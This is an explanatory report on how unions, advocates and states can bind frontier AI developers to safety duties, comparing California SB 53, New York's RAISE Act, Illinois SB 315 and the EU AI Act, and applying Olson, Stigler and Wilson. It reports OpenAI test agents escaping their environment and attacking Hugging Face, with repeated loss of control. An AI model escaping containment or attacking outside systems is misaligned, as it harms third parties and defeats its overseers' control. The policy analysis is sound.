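# Which organised groups can secure binding safety obligations from AI developers, and how concentrated compute and capital affect them

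## What a binding safety obligation is and who owes it

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most prominent are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their rivals include Google, Meta and xAI. AI safety is the effort to keep such models from doing serious harm, either because someone misuses one (to design a biological weapon, for example) or because a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The companies do much of this work voluntarily. They test models before release, publish some of the results and write policies about what they will do if a test goes badly. They can also stop doing this voluntary work, and for several years unions, laboratory employees, researchers, campaign organisations and local residents have tried to make parts of it legal duties.

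In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step human direction, escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI. According to the state's complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded in a statement to NPR that every major laboratory has run into the same problem (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

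### Four tests for a binding duty

A binding safety obligation is a duty to reduce or disclose risk that the developer cannot drop on its own and that an identified party can enforce with a sanction. This definition sets four tests. The duty must be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has met it, and a named party must owe it. Someone other than that party must be able to enforce it, and a breach must carry a sanction, such as a fine, damages or a court order. The "safety commitments" that companies and governments announce vary greatly on these tests. The examples below run from weakest to strongest.

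Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy belongs at the weak end, although it is one of the more detailed documents of its kind. The policy, first published in 2023, ties the training and release of models to safeguards. It once committed Anthropic to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards in place, a specific and potentially very expensive duty. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether or not the change was wise, Anthropic could make it alone, because the pledge had a clear duty and a clear owner but no outside enforcer and no sanction.

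The White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026, is only slightly stronger. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes undertakings on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord therefore has named parties and something like a list of duties, but NPR calls it nonbinding, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignores an agreement it signed with the president may suffer politically, but it breaks no law.

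A union contract passes all four tests. Suppose a hospital agrees with its nurses' union that no software will overrule a nurse's clinical judgement. If the hospital breaks the promise, the union files a grievance, an arbitrator hears it and can order a remedy, and in the United States a federal court will enforce the award. But only the hospital, which bought the software, owes this duty, because the company that trained the underlying model didn't sign the contract.

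An agreement with an attorney general can bind the developer itself. Attorneys general are the chief law officers of US states, and a company that needs one to close an investigation or approve a transaction may have to make written promises in exchange. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, relays a Politico report that he did so under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. This account is second-hand. The strength of any such agreement depends on its legal form. Breach can be contempt of court if a judge has entered the agreement as a court judgment, but if it is only a contract,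 the attorney general must first sue and prove the breach.

A statute can also pass every test, and it binds companies that never agreed to it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025 after a long campaign by researchers and advocacy groups. Unusually, the law requires a large developer to write and publish its own safety framework and then follow it, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws. A developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the law, and the attorney general can seek a fine. This makes a document much like Anthropic's policy enforceable, but the developer still chooses the content and may weaken it later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Had the pledge been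 in a framework under the statute, Anthropic could have removed it in the same month by the same decision, but it would have had to explain the change publicly.

### Developers and deployers

The hospital example turns on a distinction that matters for nearly every group that seeks safety rules. A developer trains an AI model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system made by someone else: an employer that screens job applicants with it, a hospital, a film studio, a city agency. (The state statutes use the verb differently. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, which is something developers do.)

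Many apparent victories over "AI companies" bind only deployers. A union bargains with its members' employer, which is seldom a company that trains frontier models. Rules for deployers can do a lot for the people they cover, but they cannot do much about how developers train, test or guard models, because deployers control none of that. Even perfect deployer rules would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents belonged to OpenAI and were in an OpenAI test, and no hospital, studio or employer was involved.

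Duties on deployers can reach developers through purchasing. The law firm Jones Day suggested in *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) that deployers review their vendor relationships in light of the law, and a large enough customer can write safety terms into its contract. This is a fairly weak way to bind developers, because a developer can decline the terms and sell to someone else. A contract also normally covers only the product the customer buys, not the developer's in-house experiments.

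The newer state laws focus instead on developers. The National Law Review reads Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) as targeting developers of frontier models, not ordinary users or companies that deploy AI tools. SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have the same focus. All three also cover a developer's internal use of a model, before any customer sees it. A large developer must regularly give the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

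### Compute and the 10^26 threshold

To say which developers owe these duties, legislators needed a line, and they drew it in compute, the computing power that goes into a model. Training consists of an immense number of additions and multiplications, each of which counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

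Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words from which it learns. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 operations. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do this, while a hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

All three state laws define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications. This threshold is practical because developers can calculate the number of operations before training begins, nobody has to agree on how dangerous a model is, and start-ups and university laboratories fall well below it. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for danger. California's legislature conceded in the findings of SB 53 that smaller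 models might one day also pose significant catastrophic risks, and from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. A legal briefing published on Mondaq in July 2026 counted only a handful of models above the threshold, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A second threshold defines large frontier developers as those that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model therefore has specified duties but faces no fine under these laws for ignoring them, although an attorney general might still act against it under general consumer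 law.

### What the four sets of rules require

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) compares the three state laws. The table below draws on that comparison and the bill texts, and adds the European Union's rules for general-purpose models in Chapter V of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
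|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | Basic duties for all; above 10^25, a presumption of "systemic risk" and further duties |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly audit | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; with systemic risk, also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
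| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Without undue delay |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No yearly audit; the Commission may evaluate a model |
| Power to stop a model on safety grounds | No | No | No | Yes, on the EU market |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
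| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for no disclosure statement | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by 2 August 2027 |

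The state laws mostly require disclosure. A large frontier developer has to explain how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it guards its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to adopt any particular threshold or safeguard. It publishes its frameworks and transparency reports on its website, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use go only to the state and are exempt from public-records law. The public gets only an anonymised yearly digest, first due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

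In all three states, companies have two duties beyond disclosure. They must follow the framework, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways of contributing: helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

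The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual audit, for which a large frontier developer must retain an independent third party with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and on the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance with the statute and, through it, with the framework that the developer wrote for itself, but the auditor has no duty to test the model. The developer also picks and pays the auditor, an arrangement with well-known weaknesses. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,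 told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence but falls short of one. In the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the law gives the office no power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The office's rule-making power may matter more than the filing, because the office can consider further reporting and publication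 requirements without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do this under SB 53.

Only the European rules let an authority take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that refuses. This power covers only the EU market, so a developer could keep training and using the model elsewhere. The European duties for models with systemic risk are also more substantive, because the provider must evaluate and mitigate the risk rather than only describe its approach.

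The penalties differ by more than the table suggests. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large" in the three states. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, while the European ceiling would be $300 million. State fines accrue per violation and could add up, but a leading developer would not notice the fine for any single violation. SB 53 passes the sanction test, which is yes or no, but its sanction probably would not change a decision worth billions, at least without the bad publicity that a lawsuit brings.

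Under the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. A union, research institute or neighbourhood association that helped to pass one of these laws cannot sue when a developer breaks it. California makes a partial exception for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue their employer for retaliating against them over a protected report. Local governments also have little room to make their own rules. SB 53 displaces city and county rules on catastrophic risk that date from 2025 or later, and SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state of Illinois.

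### In force, pending and enforced by December 2026

In early December 2026, two of the four sets of rules applied. California's SB 53 had been in force since January. The European duties had applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission had been able to fine violators since August 2026. New York's law would take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it in December 2025 and then, according to a briefing on Mondaq, signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's. Governor JB Pritzker had signed Illinois' law in early July with OpenAI's endorsement. Its registration requirement would also begin on 1 January 2027, and its audits a year later. Bills in Congress to displace state law could override all three state laws.

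Enforcement had barely begun. Bonta filed California's suit on 16 November, and no court had ruled on it. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). IBTimes UK lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of them specific to AI. The unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair ones, so that claim may still draw on SB 53. But the state requests a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, not SB 53's $1 million. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly does to children and other users, which is a different danger from the one the frontier laws address (Associated Press, *California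 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

One reason to rely on older law may be that SB 53's reporting duty fits the July attack poorly. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) described the bar as high and noted that advocates wanted it lowered to cover events like the hackings. Another category, for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, needs no injury, but it requires a showing of "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes the first judgement about that. A large, well-documented loss of control could therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

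The state also wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, a remedy that the general law offers but SB 53's penalty clause does not mention. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but it would pass all four tests, with contempt of court as the penalty for disobeying it. It could also reach further into training and testing than any of the three state statutes.

California was meanwhile considering much stronger rules for all large developers. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside safety audits and a means of emergency shutdown. In September 2026, after the hacking incidents, he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on both, and he released the result on 18 November. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes the main proposals. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline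 standards, independent bodies would test models during training, development and release, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. CalMatters adds that the state would license auditors and might assign them to developers itself, which would address Saurous's worry, and that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Newsom had already signed two related bills, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. As Random Lengths News describes them, both bills establish and oversee the auditors, but requiring developers to undergo audits is still only a proposal.

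The shutdown power is the largest departure from current California law, which has nothing like it. UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency's account in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, reports that officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that people were likely to lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

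## Sources of leverage: why some groups win rules and others do not

The audits and shutdown power that California's officials have proposed would be expensive for a few companies and give almost everyone a little protection. The standard theory of interest groups predicts that the companies will win such a contest, even in a democracy. Anyone who wants to bind AI developers has to overcome the companies' advantage.

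### Why large groups stay quiet

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will usually act together to pursue it. He granted that people are rational and, at least in economic matters, self-interested. A collective good is something that every member of a group enjoys once it exists, including those who did nothing to get it. A law that makes AI models safer is a collective good because it protects a campaigner and her apathetic neighbour equally. If the group that wants the law is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, each member will get the law or fail to get it whatever he does, so he saves himself the trouble and does nothing. The collective-action problem is that everyone can reason this way, so nobody acts, even if they all want the law and agree on how to get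 it.

The problem gets worse as a group grows. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a few members are less likely to gain enough to provide it for everyone, and finding and coordinating people gets harder. Olson therefore sorted groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would provide the benefit alone. An "intermediate" group has no such member but is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, and they may or may not reach an agreement. A "latent" group is too large for members to notice this, and they will do nothing until someone changes their incentives.

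Olson thought groups could overcome free-riding in several ways. An organisation can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. He thought most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. A group that has already organised for another purpose does not have to start from scratch. A group whose members have very unequal stakes is also more likely to act than others of its size, because the member with the most at stake may act even if the rest do not contribute.

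Olson also limited his argument to organisations with an economic purpose, and he conceded in a footnote that the theory is not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious groups. This matters for AI safety, since his main case excludes people who campaign against an AI catastrophe because they think it is right, without working out their own share of the benefit. He believed that such people rarely matter in practice, but that is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from his logic.

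### What each side would pay: an invented example

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five AI developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in all, and benefit 300 million people by $10 each, or $3 billion in all, a net gain of $2 billion for the country. (The $10 could be the value of cutting each person's chance of losing $1 million by one in 100,000.) Moving the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth 1% of what a party stands to gain or lose, so a rational party would pay no more than that to do it.

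| Who is paying | Stake in the rule | Most it would pay to move the odds by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| One of five developers | $200 million | $2 million |
| Five developers acting as one | $1 billion | $10 million |
| One citizen | $10 | 10 cents |
| 300 million citizens acting as one | $3 billion | $30 million |

If both sides acted as blocs, the public would outspend the industry three to one, but citizens have no common fund. Suppose that a point costs $1.5 million in lobbying and advertising. A single developer could pay for it alone and come out $500,000 ahead. A citizen who gives $1 buys less than a millionth of a point, which is worth about 0.000007 cents to her. On these figures, developers are a privileged group and citizens are a latent one.

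If one developer bears the whole $1 billion instead, the industry's total stake and the public's stay the same. Suppose, more realistically, that each point costs more than the last: $1 million for the first, $2 million for the second, and so on. None of the five developers would buy a third point alone, because it would cost $3 million and save that developer only $2 million. Unless they agree to share costs, the industry stops at two points, having spent $3 million. The single developer keeps buying up to the tenth point, which costs $10 million, and spends $55 million in total. Five developers could do the same through a trade association, but they would have to agree on the shares, and each would want the others to pay more. Concentration therefore raises an industry's political spending even when the rule costs the industry no more.

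The example treats political odds as something money can buy, which is only partly true. The 300 million people can also vote, and a politician who expects them to be angry may act before anyone spends money.

### Regulation as something industries obtain

The Chicago economist George Stigler went further than Olson in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that industries seek out rules as well as block them, so that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry can use the government's power to coerce, above all to keep out new competitors. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In return, the industry offers politicians the votes and resources they need, such as campaign contributions. Citizens vote rarely and on everything at once, so they have little reason to study a policy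 that costs each of them a few dollars, while the industry has a strong reason to study it.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran long hauls and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The road result fits the strong version of his thesis slightly less well, because he included road quality to represent the public's interest in undamaged highways. His results for the licensing of barbers, dentists and other occupations were weaker, and he admitted that they were "not robust".

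People now call this pattern regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. His theory is one reason to examine an AI developer's endorsement of a safety law closely. But he allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. According to a fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket, he "overclaims" in his most famous line.

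### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson also thought the theory too simple. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s to test capture and similar theories. The resulting book, which DeLong (1982) reviewed in *Models of Regulation*, covers nine regulatory programmes. Wilson concluded that a single explanation of regulation is about as useful as a single explanation of disease. He asked instead who pays and who gains, and whether each side is a small group with a lot at stake or a large group with a little. The examples in the table come from Stanford University's teaching slide *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

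| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) |

Rules on catastrophic AI risk mostly fall under entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers pay and the whole population gains. Wilson chose the name because he thought such laws need a political entrepreneur who speaks for unorganised people and earns votes or a reputation by doing so. Other AI policies belong elsewhere in the table. Nurses' demands that software not overrule them are interest-group politics, because both the nurses and the hospital have a lot at stake. A tax break for data centres is client politics. A safety licence that only the largest developers could afford would look like entrepreneurial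 politics but might work as client politics, benefiting those developers at the expense of would-be competitors and customers.

DeLong relays a good objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. That is plainly true here, because the benefit of a safety rule depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which experts dispute, and the cost of a shutdown power depends on whether the state ever uses it. This uncertainty probably makes the imbalance worse, since a developer can estimate its own costs much better than a voter can estimate how much safer a rule makes her. Many of the beneficiaries also can't vote on the rule, because a California statute protects people in Ohio and India too.

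### Power that does not depend on outspending anyone

In *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983), the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi argued that employers get their power from capital, which a few owners can direct, while workers get theirs from their numbers, which matter only once unions and parties have organised them. He and his colleagues linked stronger labour organisation to larger welfare states and lower inequality. Critics reply that employers sometimes wanted welfare programmes too.

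The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright later separated the power that workers gain by organising from the power they have because of their place in the economy. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) identified two sources of this positional power. Some workers have skills that are hard to replace, and others work at a point where a stoppage halts everything downstream. Later labour scholars added two more kinds of power, which come from the law and from public opinion. With slightly broader definitions, all four kinds also fit groups other than workers.

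Disruptive power is the ability to harm another party by withholding something it needs. In the winter of 1936–37, workers occupied a few General Motors (GM) plants in Flint, Michigan, that much of the rest of the company depended on. They crippled GM's production across the country, and in February GM recognised their union, although most of GM's workers were not members.

Organisational power comes from members, money, staff and discipline. Unions in Sweden and Denmark have long been closely tied to the funds that pay unemployment insurance. This gives workers a private reason to join, much like Olson's selective incentives, and union membership rates in both countries are among the highest in the world.

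Institutional power is leverage that existing law gives a group, such as the right to bargain, sue, vote or refuse a permit. For example, the US Clean Air Act lets ordinary citizens sue a polluter that breaks an emission limit. Under the three state laws on frontier AI, only the attorney general can bring the equivalent suit.

Societal power is the ability to win allies and persuade the public. Federal labour law gave California's farm workers no right to bargain in the 1960s, and growers could easily replace strikers. The workers' union asked shoppers around the country to stop buying table grapes, and in 1970 most of the grape growers signed contracts.

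These kinds of power change the calculation in the invented example. Suppose a new model will earn one of the five developers $5 million a day and 200 engineers can delay its release. After 40 days, the delay has cost the developer as much as the safety rule would. The engineers don't have to outspend the developer, but they face Olson's problem among themselves, since each would rather let others risk their jobs. Groups can also convert one kind of power into another. The Flint strikers used disruption to build an organisation, and the farm workers turned public sympathy into enforceable contracts.

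### Two laws that should have failed

In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed strict laws that protected the public at the expense of concentrated industries. If Olson's logic were the whole story, such laws would be rare. The political scientist Melnick quotes a passage that applies the logic to pollution: because people who want clean air are many and disorganised, while a small number of companies bear most of the cost, lawmakers can be expected to systematically neglect the public. The vehicle safety law of 1966 and the job safety law of 1970 are good tests of this logic because both created duties with outside enforcement.

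A handful of carmakers stood to pay for vehicle safety, while everyone who used the roads would benefit. At the signing, President Johnson said that 50,000 people had died on the roads the year before and that the total had risen every year (LBJ Presidential Library, *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety*, 1966), so large numbers of deaths had not been enough to produce a law. In 1966 the Senate passed one by 76 to 0 and the House by 371 to 0. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress describes the final version as much stricter than the administration's first bill.

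A scandal had intervened. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, had attacked the car industry's designs in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and GM sent investigators to look into his private life. Senators publicly rebuked the company at a hearing that its chief executive, James Roche, had to attend. That evening Nader was on all the network news programmes, according to Daugherty's history of the affair. Nader closely fits Wilson's idea of a political entrepreneur. He represented millions of people who had not organised, and GM's blunder gave him a national audience.

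The job safety law was harder to pass. *The job safety law of 1970* (MacLaury, 1981) describes a three-year struggle in Congress. In January 1968 Johnson, citing more than 14,000 deaths at work each year, proposed a bill that would have let the Secretary of Labor set and enforce standards for 50 million workers. The AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, led the bill's supporters, who included Nader and the medical researcher Irving Selikoff. The US Chamber of Commerce led industry's opposition. The Labor Department then embarrassed its own side with a booklet of gory accident photographs, many of which turned out to be 20 to 30 years old. The bill never came to a vote. MacLaury puts much of the blame on the Vietnam War, unrest in the cities and Johnson's decision not to run again, which distracted Congress and the public.

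Richard Nixon, who had called for federal action during his campaign, sent Congress his own proposal in 1969. HSI's *OSHA’s Birthday*, a short history from a training company, calls this proposal substantially weaker than Johnson's and says industry switched to supporting it once some law looked certain. Industry did not get the version it preferred. The House and Senate passed different bills, and the compromise largely followed the more liberal Senate bill, according to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*. Inspectors were enforcing the law by May 1971.

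The 1970 law is weaker evidence against Olson's theory than it seems. Workers were a large group but not a latent one, because unions had already organised many of them to bargain over pay. Olson expected large organisations that exist for other reasons to be able to lobby as a by-product. The 1966 law is harder to explain with his theory, because drivers had nothing like the AFL-CIO, and it fits Wilson's theory better.

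Both laws are also successes picked with hindsight, and many similar bills presumably failed quietly, as Johnson's did in 1968. The two laws show that concentrated industries can lose, but not that they often do. The comparison with AI is also weakened because reformers could count the people killed every day by cars and factories, while advocates of rules on catastrophic AI risk want to prevent something that has not happened. They must therefore rely on forecasts and near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face.

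### Public attention and unlikely allies

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, gives the best account of why a scandal can matter so much. It compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their rules on corporate takeovers. Managers usually got what they wanted as long as the subject had low salience, meaning that few voters noticed it or cared. Lobbying, technical expertise and seats on working groups count for most in those conditions. They help much less once salience is high, because a politician can then gain votes by opposing business. In the invented example, salience raises the price of a percentage point. If the first point costs $20 million because senators fear their voters, even the single developer, for which a point is worth $10 million, won't buy it.

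Attention fades, however, and a law needs years of detailed decisions after it passes. One example of quiet politics comes from March 1964, before job safety had become a national issue, when the Labor Department held two weeks of hearings on safety standards for government contractors. More than 100 witnesses came, and MacLaury notes that most were from industry. Few voters will follow the equivalent decisions for AI, which will include what counts as a frontier model, what an auditor must check and what New York's new office may ask developers to publish.

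Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist at Harvard Business School, disagrees with Olson about the main obstacle to influencing policy. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argues that appearing legitimate is harder than organising, and that diffuse interests find it easier to appear legitimate. For example, a campaigner for seat belts can claim to speak for everybody, while a carmaker that opposes them is obviously defending its profits. Trumbull finds that weak interests often win by allying with officials and part of industry around a story that ties their demand to the public good. His cases include consumer credit, medicines and farming in Europe and the United States.

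This is encouraging for AI safety groups, which have few members but can enlist scientists, attorneys general and sometimes a developer. But an ally inside the industry will want a say in the text, and outsiders can find it hard to tell a rule won by the kind of coalition Trumbull describes from the kind Stigler describes, which an industry acquires for its own benefit. A fair test is whether the industry partner accepted a duty it would not have chosen for itself.

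### A race against a growing industry

These theories all describe industries of roughly stable size, but AI is growing quickly. In *Regulating AI*, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) argues that this puts regulators in a race against the industry's growth. Nobody can write good rules for a new technology at the start, because people learn most of its harms by using it. But use also makes the industry larger, which gives it more political power, so by the time officials know which rules they want, they may no longer be able to pass them.

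Callander names four things that turn commercial size into political power: the number of voters who work in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy for it, its money, and whether its voters live where elections are close. A rich industry that lacks some of these can still gain considerable political power through money alone. Callander's warning example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. In *Market Competition and Political Influence*, Foarta, Callander and Sugaya model a related feedback loop in which market power brings political power, which in turn protects market power, within limits.

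Callander offers two remedies. Legislators can give authority over AI to an independent agency early, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. He asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that polices lenders, had existed before the malpractice of the 2000s. Or legislators can keep the sources of political power apart, for example by separating the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular product. Ideally the divided companies would then lobby against one another and tell officials things that a united industry would hide. An earlier paper, *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li 2024), casts some doubt on whether officials would learn more, because in its model more competition makes it harder for a regulator to get useful information from companies. Splitting up the industry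 might therefore weaken its lobby but also leave the regulator knowing less.

The idea of a race is persuasive, but Callander's chapter is a short sketch without data, and some evidence points the other way. The Mercatus Center's *Industry Size and Regulation* finds a robust correlation across US states between an industry's size and the amount of regulation it faces. As an industry grows, it seems to attract more rules as well as gain the power to resist them. The correlation can't settle the matter, because a count of rules doesn't show whether they restrain an industry or, as Stigler would suspect, protect it.

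California's record is also mixed. By 2026 the developers were much larger, yet Newsom's agencies recommended the audits and shutdown power that he had vetoed two years earlier. Officials had learned from the hacking incidents, which presumably also made inaction politically riskier. So far the incidents have mattered more than the developers' growth, but the legislature has not yet voted.

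## Labour unions

Unlike most advocates of AI safety, unions already have dues-paying members, so they have largely overcome Olson's collective-action problem, and many can legally compel an employer to negotiate. American unions have used these advantages to win rules on AI in contracts and, in September 2026, in a batch of California laws. Almost all of these rules bind deployers, mainly because of how US labour law works.

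### From a strike threat to an enforceable clause

The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935 covers most private employers in the United States. Once a majority of workers in a workplace choose a union, the employer must bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. The employer doesn't have to agree to anything, but it must meet the union, give it the information it needs to bargain, and keep existing conditions unchanged until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, the employer can impose its last offer.

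The duty to bargain would achieve little without the strike. During a strike the employer loses output and the workers lose pay, and each side must judge whether another week would cost more than giving way. An employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, so the threat of a strike works best for workers with scarce skills.

If the union wins a clause on AI, the clause becomes part of a contract that usually lasts about three years. The union normally promises not to strike during that time, and in return the employer agrees to send disputes to arbitration. Both sides first try to settle a grievance over the clause through talks, and if those fail, it goes to an arbitrator whom both must accept. Judges generally enforce the arbitrator's ruling even if they would have read the contract differently.

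### The Writers Guild strike of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days, from 2 May to 27 September 2023. (TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) gives 118 days, but that was the length of the actors' strike, which began in July.) The studios and streaming companies bargain jointly through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, so a single strike cut off most of the industry's supply of new scripts. The actors' strike then stopped most filming.

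The contract that ended the writers' strike has four main provisions on generative AI:

- Text that an AI system produces does not count as literary material or source material. A studio therefore can't hand a writer an AI draft and pay only the lower rate for a rewrite.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI software.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from an AI system.
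- The WGA reserves the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful or breaches the contract.

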